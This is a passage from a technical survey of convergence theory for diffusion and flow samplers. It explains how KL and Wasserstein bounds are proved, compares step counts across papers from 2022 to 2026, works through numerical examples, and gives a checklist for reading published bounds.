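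Conversion also worsens the dependence on ε. With R fixed, Arsenyan and colleagues list step counts of order d/ε⁴, d³/ε² and d⁴/ε² for converted results, compared with d/ε² for earlier direct proofs. The network must also be more accurate. The total variation bound is proportional to the score error, but the converted W2 bound is proportional to its square root, so the score error must be of order ε² instead of ε. Halving ε takes 16 times as many steps and a score four times as accurate under the d/ε⁴ result, but only twice as many steps and a score twice as accurate under the direct theorem.

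The converted bound may still be better, because KL theorems have milder conditions. The direct theorem for bounded data also contains the factor $e^{2bM+1}$, where b is the square of half the diameter and M limits how sharply the log density may curve upwards. For log-concave data, M is zero and the factor is only e. For clustered data of diameter 10 with M = 1, the factor is about 10²², and even a conversion with a fourth root gives a far smaller bound at any practical accuracy.

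For data on a bounded manifold, Azangulov and colleagues use a W1 bound from earlier work that avoids part of the loss from conversion. The bound divides the noise levels into intervals, and each interval contributes, up to logarithmic factors and constants, σ√d times the square root of the squared score error accumulated there, where σ is the largest noise standard deviation in the interval. This resembles diameter times total variation, with the typical length of the remaining noise in place of the diameter. For the images above, that length is 0.55 at σ = 0.01, so a score error there counts a hundred times less than in a conversion that uses the full diameter of 55.

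## How to read a KL theorem for a diffusion sampler

Most KL theorems for diffusion samplers are proved the same way. The proof compares the sampler with an ideal process that removes the noise perfectly, bounds the KL divergence between the complete paths of the two processes, and then keeps only the endpoints. Each term in a published bound comes from one step of this proof, so the proof also helps show what a theorem assumes.

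### From paths to samples

The ideal process starts from noised data with distribution $P_T$ and lowers the noise level in infinitely small steps, using the exact score. Its points follow $P_t$ at every noise level $t$, so it ends at the blurred target $P_\delta$. The sampler starts from pure noise and uses the learned score $\hat g_t$. Recording the position at every noise level gives a distribution over paths for each process.

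The chain rule that split the KL of a text into tokens also splits the KL between paths into steps. Suppose both processes are at the same point x and lower the noise level by a tiny amount h. Each adds Gaussian noise of variance h, so the next positions follow two Gaussians of equal width, with means $x+h\nabla\log p_t(x)$ and $x+h\hat g_t(x)$. By the two-Gaussian formula from the first section, their KL is

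$$\frac{\|h\,\hat g_t(x)-h\nabla\log p_t(x)\|^2}{2h}=\frac h2\,\|\hat g_t(x)-\nabla\log p_t(x)\|^2 .$$

Averaging over the ideal paths, adding up the steps and including the starting points gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{ideal paths}\,\|\,\text{sampler paths})=\mathrm{KL}(P_T\|\text{starting noise})+\frac12\int_\delta^T\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_t(X_t)-\nabla\log p_t(X_t)\|^2\,dt .$$

Girsanov's theorem makes this calculation rigorous for continuous paths. The endpoint is a function of the path, so, by the data-processing inequality, KL($P_\delta$‖Q) is at most the right-hand side.

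We can check the formula on two Gaussians, where the KL is known. Let P be a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and suppose the network has learned the exact scores of a Gaussian with the same width but mean m. The score error at noise level t is then $m/(s^2+t)$ everywhere. If the sampler also starts from the noised version of the shifted Gaussian and runs down to t = 0, the starting term is $m^2/(2(s^2+T))$ and the integral is $m^2/(2s^2)-m^2/(2(s^2+T))$. They add up to $m^2/(2s^2)$, which is the KL between the two Gaussians. For large T, half of this KL comes from noise levels below s², which is why score errors near the end of sampling matter so much.

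Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved the total-variation theorem used as an example in the first section. They explain why this argument works better in KL than in Wasserstein distance. The ideal reverse process can push two runs apart even if they share the same noise. For Gaussian data of variance σ² and the noising process that also shrinks the data, the gap between two such runs grows near the end of sampling whenever σ² exceeds 2. An early error in Wasserstein distance may therefore grow, and ruling this out takes assumptions about the data. An early error in KL cannot grow, because the data-processing inequality holds for any data.

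The textbook version of Girsanov's theorem requires a condition on the tails of the score error that may fail here. Chen and colleagues avoid this condition by approximating the sampler with processes to which the theorem applies. This gives an upper bound instead of the equality above, and an upper bound is enough for the proof.

The argument also requires both processes to add the same noise. Without noise, two paths from the same starting point separate at once if their scores differ, so the KL between paths is infinite. Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* that, for flow samplers, matching the score alone is not enough to maximise the likelihood.

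### Why the training loss fits the proof

The integral averages the squared score error over $X_t$, which follows the noised data. Training minimises the same average. We know the noise Z that we added to each training item, and by Tweedie's identity the score at $X_t$ is the average of $-Z/\sqrt t$ over all the ways of arriving at $X_t$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\hat g_t(X_t)+\frac{Z}{\sqrt t}\Big\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_t(X_t)-\nabla\log p_t(X_t)\|^2+C_t ,$$

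where $C_t$ does not depend on the network. We can estimate the left-hand side from data, and the network that minimises it also minimises the score error.

But $C_t$ is usually unknown, so we can't tell how large the score error is from the training loss alone. For example, if the data has 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates, $C_t$ is 1,536 at t = 1. A network with a loss of 1,537 would have a squared score error of 1, but we couldn't calculate that without knowing $C_t$.

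The direction of KL determines whether a proof uses the same score error that training measures. Forward KL averages the error over the ideal paths, and hence over noised data, as training does. Chen and colleagues contrast this with the interpolation method, which tracks the divergence from one step to the next and requires the score error averaged over the sampler's own states, where training does not measure it. An earlier analysis by that method also had to assume that the data satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality.

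Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, used the path argument to connect score matching with likelihood. Since log loss is forward KL plus the entropy of the data, their bound gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log q(X)]\le\frac12\int_0^T\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\hat g_t(X_t)+\frac{Z}{\sqrt t}\Big\|^2dt+\text{constant},$$

under regularity conditions and with the corresponding constant. Here q is the density of a sampler with infinitely small steps. Minimising this integral is therefore an approximate form of maximum likelihood.

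The link holds only if training weights the noise levels as the integral does. Many developers instead give equal weight to errors in predicting the noise. For the process that also shrinks the data, this multiplies the squared score error at time t by $1-e^{-2t}$, while the KL bound weights all times equally. This factor is 0.02 at t = 0.01 and almost 1 at t = 5, so the same score error counts about one-fiftieth as much near the end of sampling as near the start. When Song and colleagues switched to the weighting from the bound, log loss improved on every dataset and architecture they tried, but the Fréchet Inception distance, a common measure of image quality, became slightly worse. A developer who wants good-looking images may therefore have reason to prefer a weighting with a weaker KL guarantee.

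### The cost of finite steps

A real sampler computes the learned score at the start of each step and holds it fixed until the next step. The integral therefore contains the difference between this fixed score and the true score at the current time. This difference has two parts, the learned score's error at the start of the step and the change in the true score since then. The squared difference is at most twice the sum of the squares of these two parts.

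The added noise moves a path about √(dh) during a step of length h. If the score changes by at most L times the distance moved, its squared change is at most about L²dh, and adding this up over time T gives L²dhT. Chen and colleagues obtain this term, plus a smaller one that depends on the average length of the data. Their theorem bounds total variation, so it contains the square root of L²dhT.

Many data distributions have no useful L, because the score changes more and more sharply as the noise disappears. Benton, De Bortoli and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly d-Linear Convergence Bounds for Diffusion Models via Stochastic Localization*, replace the worst-case slope of the score with an average one. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance of the clean item given its noisy version. The slope of the score is $\Sigma_t/t^2-I/t$, where I is the identity matrix, and an identity from the theory of stochastic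 localization states that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_t]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_t^2]}{t^2}.$$

The average squared slope is thus mostly a derivative of something bounded, so its integral stays small even if the slope is occasionally enormous. Benton and colleagues also let the steps shrink in proportion to the remaining time. With half of the N steps equally long and half shrinking towards the end, the contribution to KL is of order

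$$\frac{d\,(T+\log(1/\delta))^2}{N}$$

for any data with a finite second moment.

### One theorem, term by term

Jain and Zhang (2025), in *A Sharp KL-Convergence Analysis for Diffusion Models under Minimal Assumptions*, improve the dependence on the step count. In each update, their sampler moves back along the flow by the length of two steps and then adds enough noise to go forward again by one. Up to a constant factor, and in the present notation, they prove

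$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\delta\|Q)\lesssim(d+m_2)\,e^{-T}+d^2c^3K+T\,\varepsilon_{\text{score}}^2 .$$

Here K is the number of steps, m₂ is the average squared length of a data item, and c controls the step size, which is c·min(1, t) at time t. To cover the whole time range, c must be about (log(1/δ) + T)/K.

The power c³ comes from the smoothing inequality in the last section. On the smooth path of the flow, the score changes by order h during a step, so the position is off by about h². Adding noise of variance h turns this distance into a KL of order h⁴/h = h³ per step. In the standard argument, the added noise makes the score change by about √h within a step, so the KL per step is of order h².

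Suppose the data are images with 3,072 values, scaled so that m₂ is also 3,072, and let δ be 10⁻⁵. The starting-noise term is then 6,144·e⁻ᵀ. The right column gives the last section's direct bound on the same error, W2²/(2(e²ᵀ − 1)), where W2² is at most 6,144.

| Time horizon T | Starting-noise term in the theorem (nats) | Direct bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.000006 |
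| 15 | 0.0019 | below 10⁻⁹ |

The theorem's term is far from sharp, decaying as e⁻ᵀ instead of e⁻²ᵀ, but this matters little. Doubling T makes up the difference, and the other terms grow only polynomially in T.

With T = 15, log(1/δ) + T is 26.5, and the finite-step term is about 1.8 × 10¹¹/K². Reducing it to 0.02 nats takes about 3 million steps, compared with about 110 million for the corresponding term in Benton and colleagues' theorem. Neither paper gives the constant factor, so these figures show only how the bounds scale. The new theorem also requires K to exceed d(log(1/δ) + T), which is about 81,000 here. With that many steps, the old and new terms are both about 27 nats, so the new rate is an improvement only for samplers with far more steps than anyone uses.

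The last term contains the average squared score error over the time horizon. To keep it below 0.02 nats at T = 15, the root mean squared error must be at most 0.037 for the whole image, or 0.0007 per pixel value. For most of the time horizon, the score itself is about 1 per value. Aghapour and Bayraktar (2026), in *When Diffusion Model Can Ignore Dimension*, point out that such errors quickly make a total-variation bound uninformative. In an image with 65,536 values, a squared prediction error of 1 is an error of only 1/256 per value, yet the resulting bound on total variation may be close to 1. They see this as a reason to work with KL directly. A KL of this size still limits the extra code length, but it gives no useful bound on event probabilities.

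Aghapour and Bayraktar also prove one of the few KL theorems with explicit constants. It applies to mixtures of equally wide Gaussians, and its noising process does not shrink the data. The starting error is at most R/(2T), where R is the average squared length of an item and T is now the largest noise variance. With R = 3,072, lowering this to 0.0002 nats takes a T of 7.7 million, but T does not appear in the finite-step term. For K steps, the finite-step term is

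$$\frac{4H}{K}\Big(2+\log\frac{R}{2H\eta}\Big)^2,$$

where H is the entropy of the choice of mixture component and η is the final noise variance plus the variance of each component (the logarithm counts as zero if it is negative). Suppose each image corresponds to 32 tokens with 4,096 equally likely values each, so that H is 266 nats, and let η be 10⁻⁵. The term is then about 250 nats for 1,000 steps. Even where no constants are hidden and the dimension d does not appear, the guarantee is uninformative at realistic step counts.

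### Step counts from 2022 to 2026

Before 2022, the available bounds either grew exponentially with the dimension or required strong conditions on the data or the score error. Chen and colleagues avoided both problems for data with Lipschitz scores. For bounded data without a density, they applied their theorem to the blurred target, but the step count then grew like d⁷ for data of radius √d. Benton and colleagues report that a follow-up reduced the growth to d², and their own theorem reduced it to d.

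The next results improved how the number of steps depends on the accuracy ε. According to Zhang and colleagues, Li and Yan needed only d/ε steps to reach a total variation distance of ε, bounding that distance recursively instead of using Girsanov's theorem. Jain and Zhang then proved the same step count for a KL divergence of ε², which is stronger because it implies the total variation bound by Pinsker's inequality.

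Jiao, Zhou and Li (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Analysis of DDPM for General Distributions*, analyse the standard DDPM sampler and reduce the dependence on the dimension d. Their constant L bounds the product of the noise variance and the slope of the score, and this bound need hold only with high probability over the noised data. L is 1 for any Gaussian and at most logarithmic in d for data with independent coordinates.

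All the theorems in the table below assume a finite second moment and an accurate score. The step counts leave out constants and logarithms, and the last column uses d = 3,072 and ε = 0.1.

| Theorem | Guarantee | Further assumption | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | TV ≤ ε for P | true scores Lipschitz with constant L | L²d/ε² | 307,000·L² |
| Benton and colleagues, 2023 | KL ≤ ε² for $P_\delta$ | none | d/ε² | 307,000 |
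| Li and Yan | TV ≤ ε for $P_\delta$ | none | d/ε | 31,000 |
| Jain and Zhang, 2025 | KL ≤ ε² for $P_\delta$ | none | d/ε | 31,000 |
| Jiao and colleagues, 2025 | KL ≤ ε² for $P_\delta$ | typical slope of the score at most L | √d·min(√d, L)/ε | 550 for L = 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | KL ≤ ε² for a distribution within ε of P in W2 | limited slope of the learned score | √d/ε | 550 |

With δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 15, the logarithms multiply the step count from Benton and colleagues by about 700. It also matters whether ε bounds the KL or its square root. A step count of d/ε for KL ≤ ε would be the same result as d/ε² for KL ≤ ε², but a reader who overlooked the exponent would mistake it for the newer rate. Writing the KL bound as a function of the step count N avoids this confusion. The bound falls like d/N for Benton and colleagues, d²/N² for Jain and Zhang, and dL²/N² for Jiao and colleagues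 when L is below √d.

Jiao and colleagues also prove that the standard sampler's KL error cannot be better than d/N² in general. Even with exact scores and Gaussian data, the variance of each coordinate has a relative error of order 1/N. KL is quadratic in this error and adds up over the d coordinates, which gives d/N². Faster convergence requires a different algorithm, such as the rejection sampler that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026 (see the section on data without a density). Its number of steps grows only as a power of log(1/ε). *High-accuracy and dimension-free sampling with diffusions* (2026) achieves a similar rate for bounded data with added Gaussian noise, but Chen and colleagues note that it needs a stronger assumption on the tails of the score error.

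Xun and Price (2026) prove in *Query Lower Bounds for Diffusion Sampling* that, in the worst case, any method that learns about the data only through approximate scores needs about √d score evaluations in dimension d, even to bring total variation below 0.99. Their lower bound allows for score errors that are small on average, as the theorems above do.

A simplified version of their hard case is a mixture of n narrow Gaussians centred at random corners of a d-dimensional cube, where the sampler is not given n. At high noise levels, the score averages over so many centres that it is almost the same as the score of a mixture over all corners. At low noise levels, a query point is almost never near a centre, so the score estimate can return any answer there and still have a small average error. The sampler can find the centres only within a narrow band of noise levels, whose position depends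 on n. The logarithm of n can be anything up to order d, and each noise level covers a range of order √d, so the sampler has to try about √d levels.

Under the assumptions of Xun and Price, the best general upper bound is still about d. Jiao and colleagues conjecture that their L is at most polylogarithmic for every distribution with a density, which would close this gap. Samplers often produce good images in far fewer than √d steps, so either real data must be much easier than the hard case, or good images must require much less accuracy than a small total variation distance.

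### How loose is the path argument?

Applying the data-processing inequality discards everything about the paths except their endpoints. When two processes have similar endpoints but very different paths, the bound greatly overstates the error.

We can solve the case of standard Gaussian data exactly. The noising process that also shrinks the data leaves this distribution unchanged, so the score is −x at all times. Suppose the sampler starts from the correct distribution, uses the exact score, and takes 500 steps of size h = 0.01, so that T = 5. In each coordinate, the output has variance of about 1 + h, so the KL between the data and the output is about h²/4, while the KL between paths is about hT.

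| | KL between paths (nats) | KL between endpoints (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 0.05 | 0.000025 |
| 3,072 coordinates | 153 | 0.08 |

Halving the step size h halves the KL between paths but divides the KL between endpoints by four. The sampler's score lags behind the path, and in any single run this lag is mostly random and about √h in size. Averaged over all runs through a given point, the random parts largely cancel, leaving a lag of about h. The KL between paths includes the random parts in full, but the distribution of the endpoints depends only on the averages.

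Benton and colleagues noted that the KL between paths is of order d/N in the worst case, for example when the data are a single point, so their method could not give a faster rate without a significant change. Wu and Zhang make such a change by following the KL between the distributions at each noise level instead of comparing paths. They bound the rate at which this KL changes, which they call entropy production, and obtain a finite-step error of order h² instead of h, but with a constant that grows polynomially in 1/δ.

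Jiao and colleagues also compare paths, but their ideal process moves back along the exact flow about one step too far and then adds fresh noise. It has the right distribution at every step, though its paths differ from the usual reverse paths. A DDPM step adds noise of the same variance, and its mean differs from the ideal one only by order h², so the two-Gaussian formula gives a KL divergence of order h³ per step. Jiao and colleagues use this combination of flow and noise only in the proof, so their theorem covers the standard sampler, while Jain and Zhang build it into their sampler.

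The score-error term can be loose as well. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian in the plane and the learned score equals the true score plus the vector (−x₂, x₁). This error pushes points around circles centred at the origin, along which the density is constant, so with infinitely small steps the distribution never changes. The average squared error is 2, and over time T = 5 the path argument gives a bound of 10 nats, although the true KL is zero.

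Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) generalize this in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*. They split any score error into the gradient of a function and a remainder that moves probability around without changing the distribution of the noised data. Under regularity conditions, they bound the KL by the gradient part alone. They also show that the standard bound has no converse, because no increasing function of the total score error is a lower bound on any divergence between P and Q. So although a small score error can certify a sampler, a large one does not prove that its samples are bad. If the learned score is the exact score of some other distribution, as with the shifted Gaussian, the error is a pure gradient. Song and colleagues show that their bound is then an equality, provided the starting noise also matches that distribution.

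Khelifa and colleagues estimated the gradient part for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. For the smallest network, the gradient part had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a Fréchet distance that measures sample quality, compared with 0.76 for the total error. For the largest network, the figures were 0.97 and 0.94. The gradient part was therefore the better diagnostic in these experiments, though only slightly for the largest network. Their estimate of the gradient part may be too low because it relies on a second network of limited capacity.

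### What remains unproved about training

*From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) points out that the main sampling theorems assume an accurate score. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that guarantees for training were out of reach because they would require understanding how neural networks behave during optimisation.

The theorem also suggests that no method can learn the score efficiently for all data. It reduces sampling to learning the score, so an efficient way to learn the score would also be an efficient way to learn the distribution. Earlier work gives evidence that no efficient learning algorithm exists for some families, including certain mixtures of Gaussians. If so, their scores can't be learned efficiently either.

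Some papers now derive the score error from the number of training items. *Diffusion Score Estimation with Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), for example, proves a finite-sample bound for shallow networks and inserts it into the theorem by Benton and colleagues. Such a result is more complete, but a reader should check whether it covers the network that training actually finds or only the best network in a class.

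### A checklist for a published bound

- Which distribution comes first in the KL? Letters are no guide. Benton and colleagues write q for the data and p for the model, while Jain and Zhang write p for the data and p̂ for the model. If the data come first, the bound is on forward KL and does not by itself control unbounded averages.
- Is the target P or $P_\delta$? If it is $P_\delta$, a separate Wasserstein bound must cover the blur, and it matters whether the step count grows with log(1/δ) or with a power of 1/δ.
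- Does ε bound the KL, its square root or total variation?
- How does the theorem measure the score error? Chen and colleagues limit it at every step, Jain and Zhang average it over time, and Benton and colleagues add it up, so the same symbol can stand for quantities that differ by a factor of T. Some theorems also limit the slope of the learned score, which a small training loss does not ensure.
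- What do the other symbols mean? T is a time horizon in most papers but the number of steps for Jiao and colleagues. Jain and Zhang use m₂ for the average squared length of the data, and Chen and colleagues use almost the same symbol for its square root.
- Does the theorem apply at the intended number of steps, and does it state its constants?
- Does the paper assume the score error or derive it from training data? If it derives the error, for which networks and which training procedure?

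## How to read a Wasserstein theorem for a diffusion or flow sampler

A direct Wasserstein proof compares positions, whereas a KL proof compares the probabilities of whole paths. In the Wasserstein proof, we run the ideal process and the sampler with the same random noise and track the distance between them. The two final positions form a coupling, so their root mean squared distance is an upper bound on W2. Most of the assumptions in a W2 theorem are there to keep this distance from growing.

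### Two runs with the same noise

Take the simplest noising process, which adds Gaussian noise without shrinking the data. At noise level t, let x be the position of the ideal run and y that of the sampler. Both now lower the noise level by h. The shared noise cancels when we subtract the new positions, which leaves

$$x'-y'=\big[x+h\nabla\log p_t(x)\big]-\big[y+h\nabla\log p_t(y)\big]+h\big[\nabla\log p_t(y)-\hat g_t(y)\big]+r .$$

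The difference between the first two brackets is the old gap after a step with the exact score. The third bracket is the score error, and r is the error from holding the score fixed during the step. Suppose a step with the exact score multiplies distances by at most $1+hb_t$, where a negative $b_t$ means that the runs move closer. An error made at noise level t then passes through all the later steps, which multiply it by at most

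$$G_t=\exp\Big(\int_\delta^t b_s\,ds\Big).$$

The final gap is at most $G_T$ times the starting gap, plus the sum of the errors introduced at each step, each multiplied by that step's $G_t$. Early stopping adds the usual √(dδ) term.

The starting gap is the W2 distance between $P_T$ and pure noise. Pairing each noised item with the noise added to it shows that this distance is at most the root mean squared length of a data item. For data with mean zero and light tails, Beyler and Bach show that the distance also shrinks like 1/√T. If each item has 3,072 independent values of unit variance, the first bound is 55, but the true distance at T = 100 is about 2.8.

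### When the runs move closer

The slope of the score is $\Sigma_t/t^2-I/t$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the clean item given its noisy version. A step therefore brings the runs closer if the variance given by $\Sigma_t$ is below $t$ in every direction.

For log-concave data, the covariance never exceeds t. Adding Gaussian noise to a log-concave distribution leaves it log-concave, so the score never slopes upwards and no step pushes the runs apart. Adding a lot of noise has the same effect on other data. If the data lie within distance R of the origin, the covariance is at most R², so every step above noise level R² brings the runs closer. Beyler and Bach remark that papers that assume log-concave data study only this easy part of sampling.

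Below noise level R², the runs can separate. Suppose the data are −R or R with equal probability. A noisy item halfway between them gives no hint of where it came from, so the variance of the clean item is R². The general bound on the slope is exact there, and adding it up gives

$$G_T=\frac{\delta}{T}\,\exp\Big(\frac{R^2}{\delta}-\frac{R^2}{T}\Big)$$

for a diffusion sampler and the square root of this for a flow sampler. This is the source of the exponential constants in W2 theorems for bounded data.

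With R = 1, T = 100 and δ = 0.01, the factor for a flow sampler is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Two runs that start extremely close together on either side of zero separate by this factor, but very few runs start there. If we shift every starting point by 0.1, about 0.4% of the runs end near the other data value, and the outputs move by about 0.09 in W2, while the theorem's bound is 5 × 10¹⁸. The bound is this loose partly because it is proportional to the starting error. A shift 100 times smaller reduces the true W2 only about twelvefold, so no proportional bound can have a small constant.

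Recent theorems cover data between the log-concave and the merely bounded case. *Enhanced convergence guarantees of score-based generative models* (Zhang, Pang and Wang, 2026) assumes weak log-concavity, which means that the average upward curvature of −log p between two points is at least α minus a deficit. This deficit is at most M for nearby points and fades to zero for distant ones. Mixtures of equally wide Gaussians satisfy this condition. However, the constants are still exponential in quantities such as M, and the paper leaves a polynomial dependence to future work.

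*Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) avoids constants that grow exponentially with the spatial extent of the data. The log density must be a strongly concave function plus a perturbation that changes by at most $K\|x-y\|^\beta$ between any two points x and y, with β at most 1. This is an improvement for widely spread data, but K can be large for separated clusters. For two Gaussians of width 1 centred at −r and r, we can take β = 1 and K = r. The exact flow from a standard Gaussian to this mixture has slope $e^{r^2/2}$ at the midpoint, the ratio of the two densities there. At r = 5 the slope is about 270,000, so any bound based on the largest slope must be at least that large. The corresponding factor in a theorem by Arsenyan and colleagues is 3 × 10¹⁴.

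### No data-processing inequality

A KL proof doesn't need to bound how much a sampler's steps stretch distances, because the data-processing inequality ensures that applying the same step to two distributions can't increase the KL between them. Wasserstein distance has no such inequality. For example, multiplying every sample from both distributions by 10 multiplies W2 by 10 but leaves KL unchanged.

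Arsenyan and colleagues show how this affects even a perfect sampler on Gaussian data. Suppose the target is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and variance v, and the sampler uses the exact score and infinitely small steps. Its only error is that it starts from noise with mean 0. The score at noise level t has slope −1/(v + t), so a step of size h multiplies the gap between the means by 1 − h/(v + t). From noise level s down to zero, these factors multiply to v/(v + s).

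For the process that also shrinks the data by $e^{-T}$, the noise variance relative to the data is $e^{2T}-1$. The share of the original gap μ that remains in the output is therefore

$$\frac{v}{e^{2T}+v-1}.$$

| Target variance v | Share of the mean gap left at T = 2 | T needed to leave 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 6.9 |

In KL, by contrast, one rate holds for every target. KL(P‖Q) is at most $e^{-2T}$ times KL(P‖γ), where γ is the standard Gaussian, so at T = 2 the initial divergence falls at least 55-fold whatever v is. Lemma 1 of Arsenyan and colleagues states that no such rate exists for W2. For any fixed T, some Gaussian target leaves the output almost as far from P as pure noise was. With mean 0 and variance 10,000, for example, the output at T = 2 has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 100, and W2 has fallen only from 99 to 90. (The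 lemma also states the KL rate for total variation, but this fails for targets with very distant means, where total variation is close to 1 both before and after sampling.)

Increasing T fixes this, and T needs to grow only like half the logarithm of v. But v is the variance in the worst direction, which can still be much larger than 1 after every pixel value is scaled to unit variance. For example, if overall brightness accounts for a quarter of the variance of an image with 3,072 values, the variance in that direction is 768. A gap in mean brightness then shrinks by only 7% at T = 2, but by 97% at T = 5.

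### Where a theorem measures the score error

The equation for the gap evaluates the score error at y, the sampler's own position. Training minimises the error at x, which follows the noised data. We can rearrange the equation so that the error appears at x:

$$x'-y'=h\big[\nabla\log p_t(x)-\hat g_t(x)\big]+\big[x+h\hat g_t(x)\big]-\big[y+h\hat g_t(y)\big]+r .$$

In this version, the old gap passes through a step with the learned score, and we know much less about a trained network's slope than about the true score's. Beyler and Bach use this version and assume that the learned score satisfies the same slope bound as the true one, but they stress that the training objective doesn't enforce this. Any excess slope enters the exponent, so an excess of 0.1 over a range of noise levels of length 100 multiplies the bound by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

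| Theorem | Where the score error must be small | Condition on the slope of the learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Most KL theorems for diffusion samplers | on average over the noised data | none |
| Arsenyan and colleagues, W2 | at every point | none |
| Zhang and colleagues, W2 | on average over the sampler's own states | none |
| Beyler and Bach, W2 | on average over the noised data | same bound as for the true score |

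An error bound at every point is a strong assumption, because there are almost no training items far from the data. Arsenyan and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small average error over the sampler's own states. This is a weaker requirement, but those states depend on the learned score, and training doesn't control the error there. Zhang and colleagues add that their bound also holds with the error averaged over noised data if the learned score is Lipschitz. Stéphanovitch lists 14 W2 results for diffusion and flow samplers. Six measure the error over noised data, six over the sampler's own states, one at every point, and one along an auxiliary process.

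Beyler and Bach show that no proof can drop the slope condition, at least for flow samplers. They add α‖x‖x to the exact score. A small enough α makes the average error over noised data as small as we like, because noised data are rarely far from the origin. But the added term grows with the square of the distance from the origin, so a run that starts far enough out reaches infinity in finite time. This happens with positive probability for every α > 0, and the moments of the output are then infinite. A real sampler with finite steps gives finite outputs, but their moments grow without limit as the steps shrink. Beyler and Bach conjecture that diffusion samplers can fail in the same way.

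KL theorems for diffusion samplers remain valid for such scores, because runaway outputs are rare and barely affect forward KL. Beyler and Bach see this as further evidence against KL. They are right for someone who needs accurate averages of unbounded quantities, but if the outputs can be clipped to a known range, it may matter more that KL theorems don't require slope conditions.

### Random errors in the score

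A coupling proof can separate systematic score errors from random ones. Suppose each evaluation of the score returns the network's answer plus fresh noise with mean zero, for example because a remote server compresses its answers by random rounding. In the bound by Arsenyan and colleagues, the score error contributes a multiple of

$$2\,\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}+\sqrt h\;\varepsilon_{\text{noise}},$$

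where h is the largest step, $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the systematic error per coordinate and $\varepsilon_{\text{noise}}$ is the standard deviation of the random part. Systematic errors push every step in the same direction, whereas random ones largely cancel. At h = 0.01, a random error counts one-twentieth as much as a systematic error of the same size, and its contribution vanishes as the number of steps grows.

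Arsenyan and colleagues tested this on pretrained diffusion models for three image collections, CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels), CelebA-HQ and LSUN-Church (both 256 by 256). At every step they added independent noise to each coordinate of the score, with a standard deviation between 0.25 and 4. At high noise levels the score is about 1 per coordinate, so even the middle of this range is a large disturbance. They generated 8,192 images per setting for CIFAR-10 and CelebA-HQ and computed the Fréchet Inception distance. It rose only moderately for standard deviations up to about 1 on CelebA-HQ and about 2 on CIFAR-10.

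Uniform, Gaussian, Laplace and heavy-tailed Student noise of the same scale gave nearly the same results. On CIFAR-10, image quality also improved at a similar rate with and without noise as the number of steps rose from 250 to 1,000. Beyond a certain noise level, quality dropped sharply, which the theorem doesn't explain.

KL bounds can also have this robustness when the added noise is Gaussian. The usual KL argument treats the noise as an ordinary score error. For 3,072 coordinates, noise of standard deviation 1 and T = 5, this adds 15,360 nats to the bound, however many steps the sampler takes. But Gaussian noise only makes the sampler's own noise slightly larger, and counting it that way gives about 77 nats for 1,000 steps and half as much for 2,000. That is still too much for a useful guarantee, but it goes to zero as the step size shrinks.

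### Step counts in 2025 and 2026

The same cancellation explains why W2 step counts fell from d/ε² to √d/ε. In each step of a diffusion sampler, holding the score fixed causes an error of order $h^{3/2}$, most of which is random with mean zero given the earlier steps. Earlier proofs applied the triangle inequality at every step, which adds the errors as if they all pointed the same way and gives a total of T√h over T/h steps. Arsenyan and colleagues track the squared gap instead. The squares of uncorrelated errors add, so the total is √T·h, which is about 32 times smaller for 1,000 steps.

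Beyler and Bach prove the faster rate only for exact scores. With a learned score, their bound for diffusion samplers is of order √h. For flow samplers, they obtain order h with ordinary steps and h² with Heun's method, which evaluates the score twice per step and averages the results.

Zhang and colleagues compare step counts for reaching W2 ≤ ε. The table below gives their main W2 entries and adds the theorem by Arsenyan and colleagues. "Smooth in time" means the score must also change at a limited rate as the noise level changes. The last column is for images with 3,072 values and an error of 0.01 per value, which gives ε = 0.55. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

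| Sampler | Year | Assumptions | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | 2025 | log-concave data, smooth in time | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Standard diffusion | 2025 | weakly log-concave data | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Standard diffusion (Arsenyan and colleagues) | 2025 | for example, strongly log-concave data, or bounded data whose log density curves upwards by at most a fixed amount | √d/ε | 100 |
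| Flow | 2025 | weakly log-concave data, smooth in time | √d/ε | 100 |
| Standard diffusion (Zhang and colleagues) | 2026 | weakly log-concave data | √d/ε | 100 |
| Poisson midpoint (Zhang and colleagues) | 2026 | weakly log-concave data, smooth in time | √d/ε^(2/3) | 82 |

The Poisson midpoint method divides each step into k small ones. It reuses the score from the start of the step, but at each small step, with probability 1/k, it computes a new score and makes a correction k times as large as that small step alone would need. On average the corrections are right and there is one per step, so each step takes about two score evaluations. In the example, 82 steps therefore take about 164 evaluations, more than the 100 that the standard sampler needs. At an error of 0.001 per value, the method needs about 380 steps, or 760 evaluations, compared with 1,000 for the standard sampler. The better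 exponent thus reduces the number of evaluations only at high accuracy, and the constants could outweigh it even there.

The step count stated in a paper doesn't always match the printed formula. Zhang and colleagues give the step-size error in their main theorem as √(Tdh), which would require d/ε² steps. Their proof outline gives √(Td)·h, which matches their stated step count of √d/ε. The constants may also depend on d. They don't for mixtures of equally wide Gaussians whose centres stay within a fixed distance of the origin, but Zhang and colleagues say they can't guarantee this when the components have different covariances.

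### The W2 bound for flow samplers

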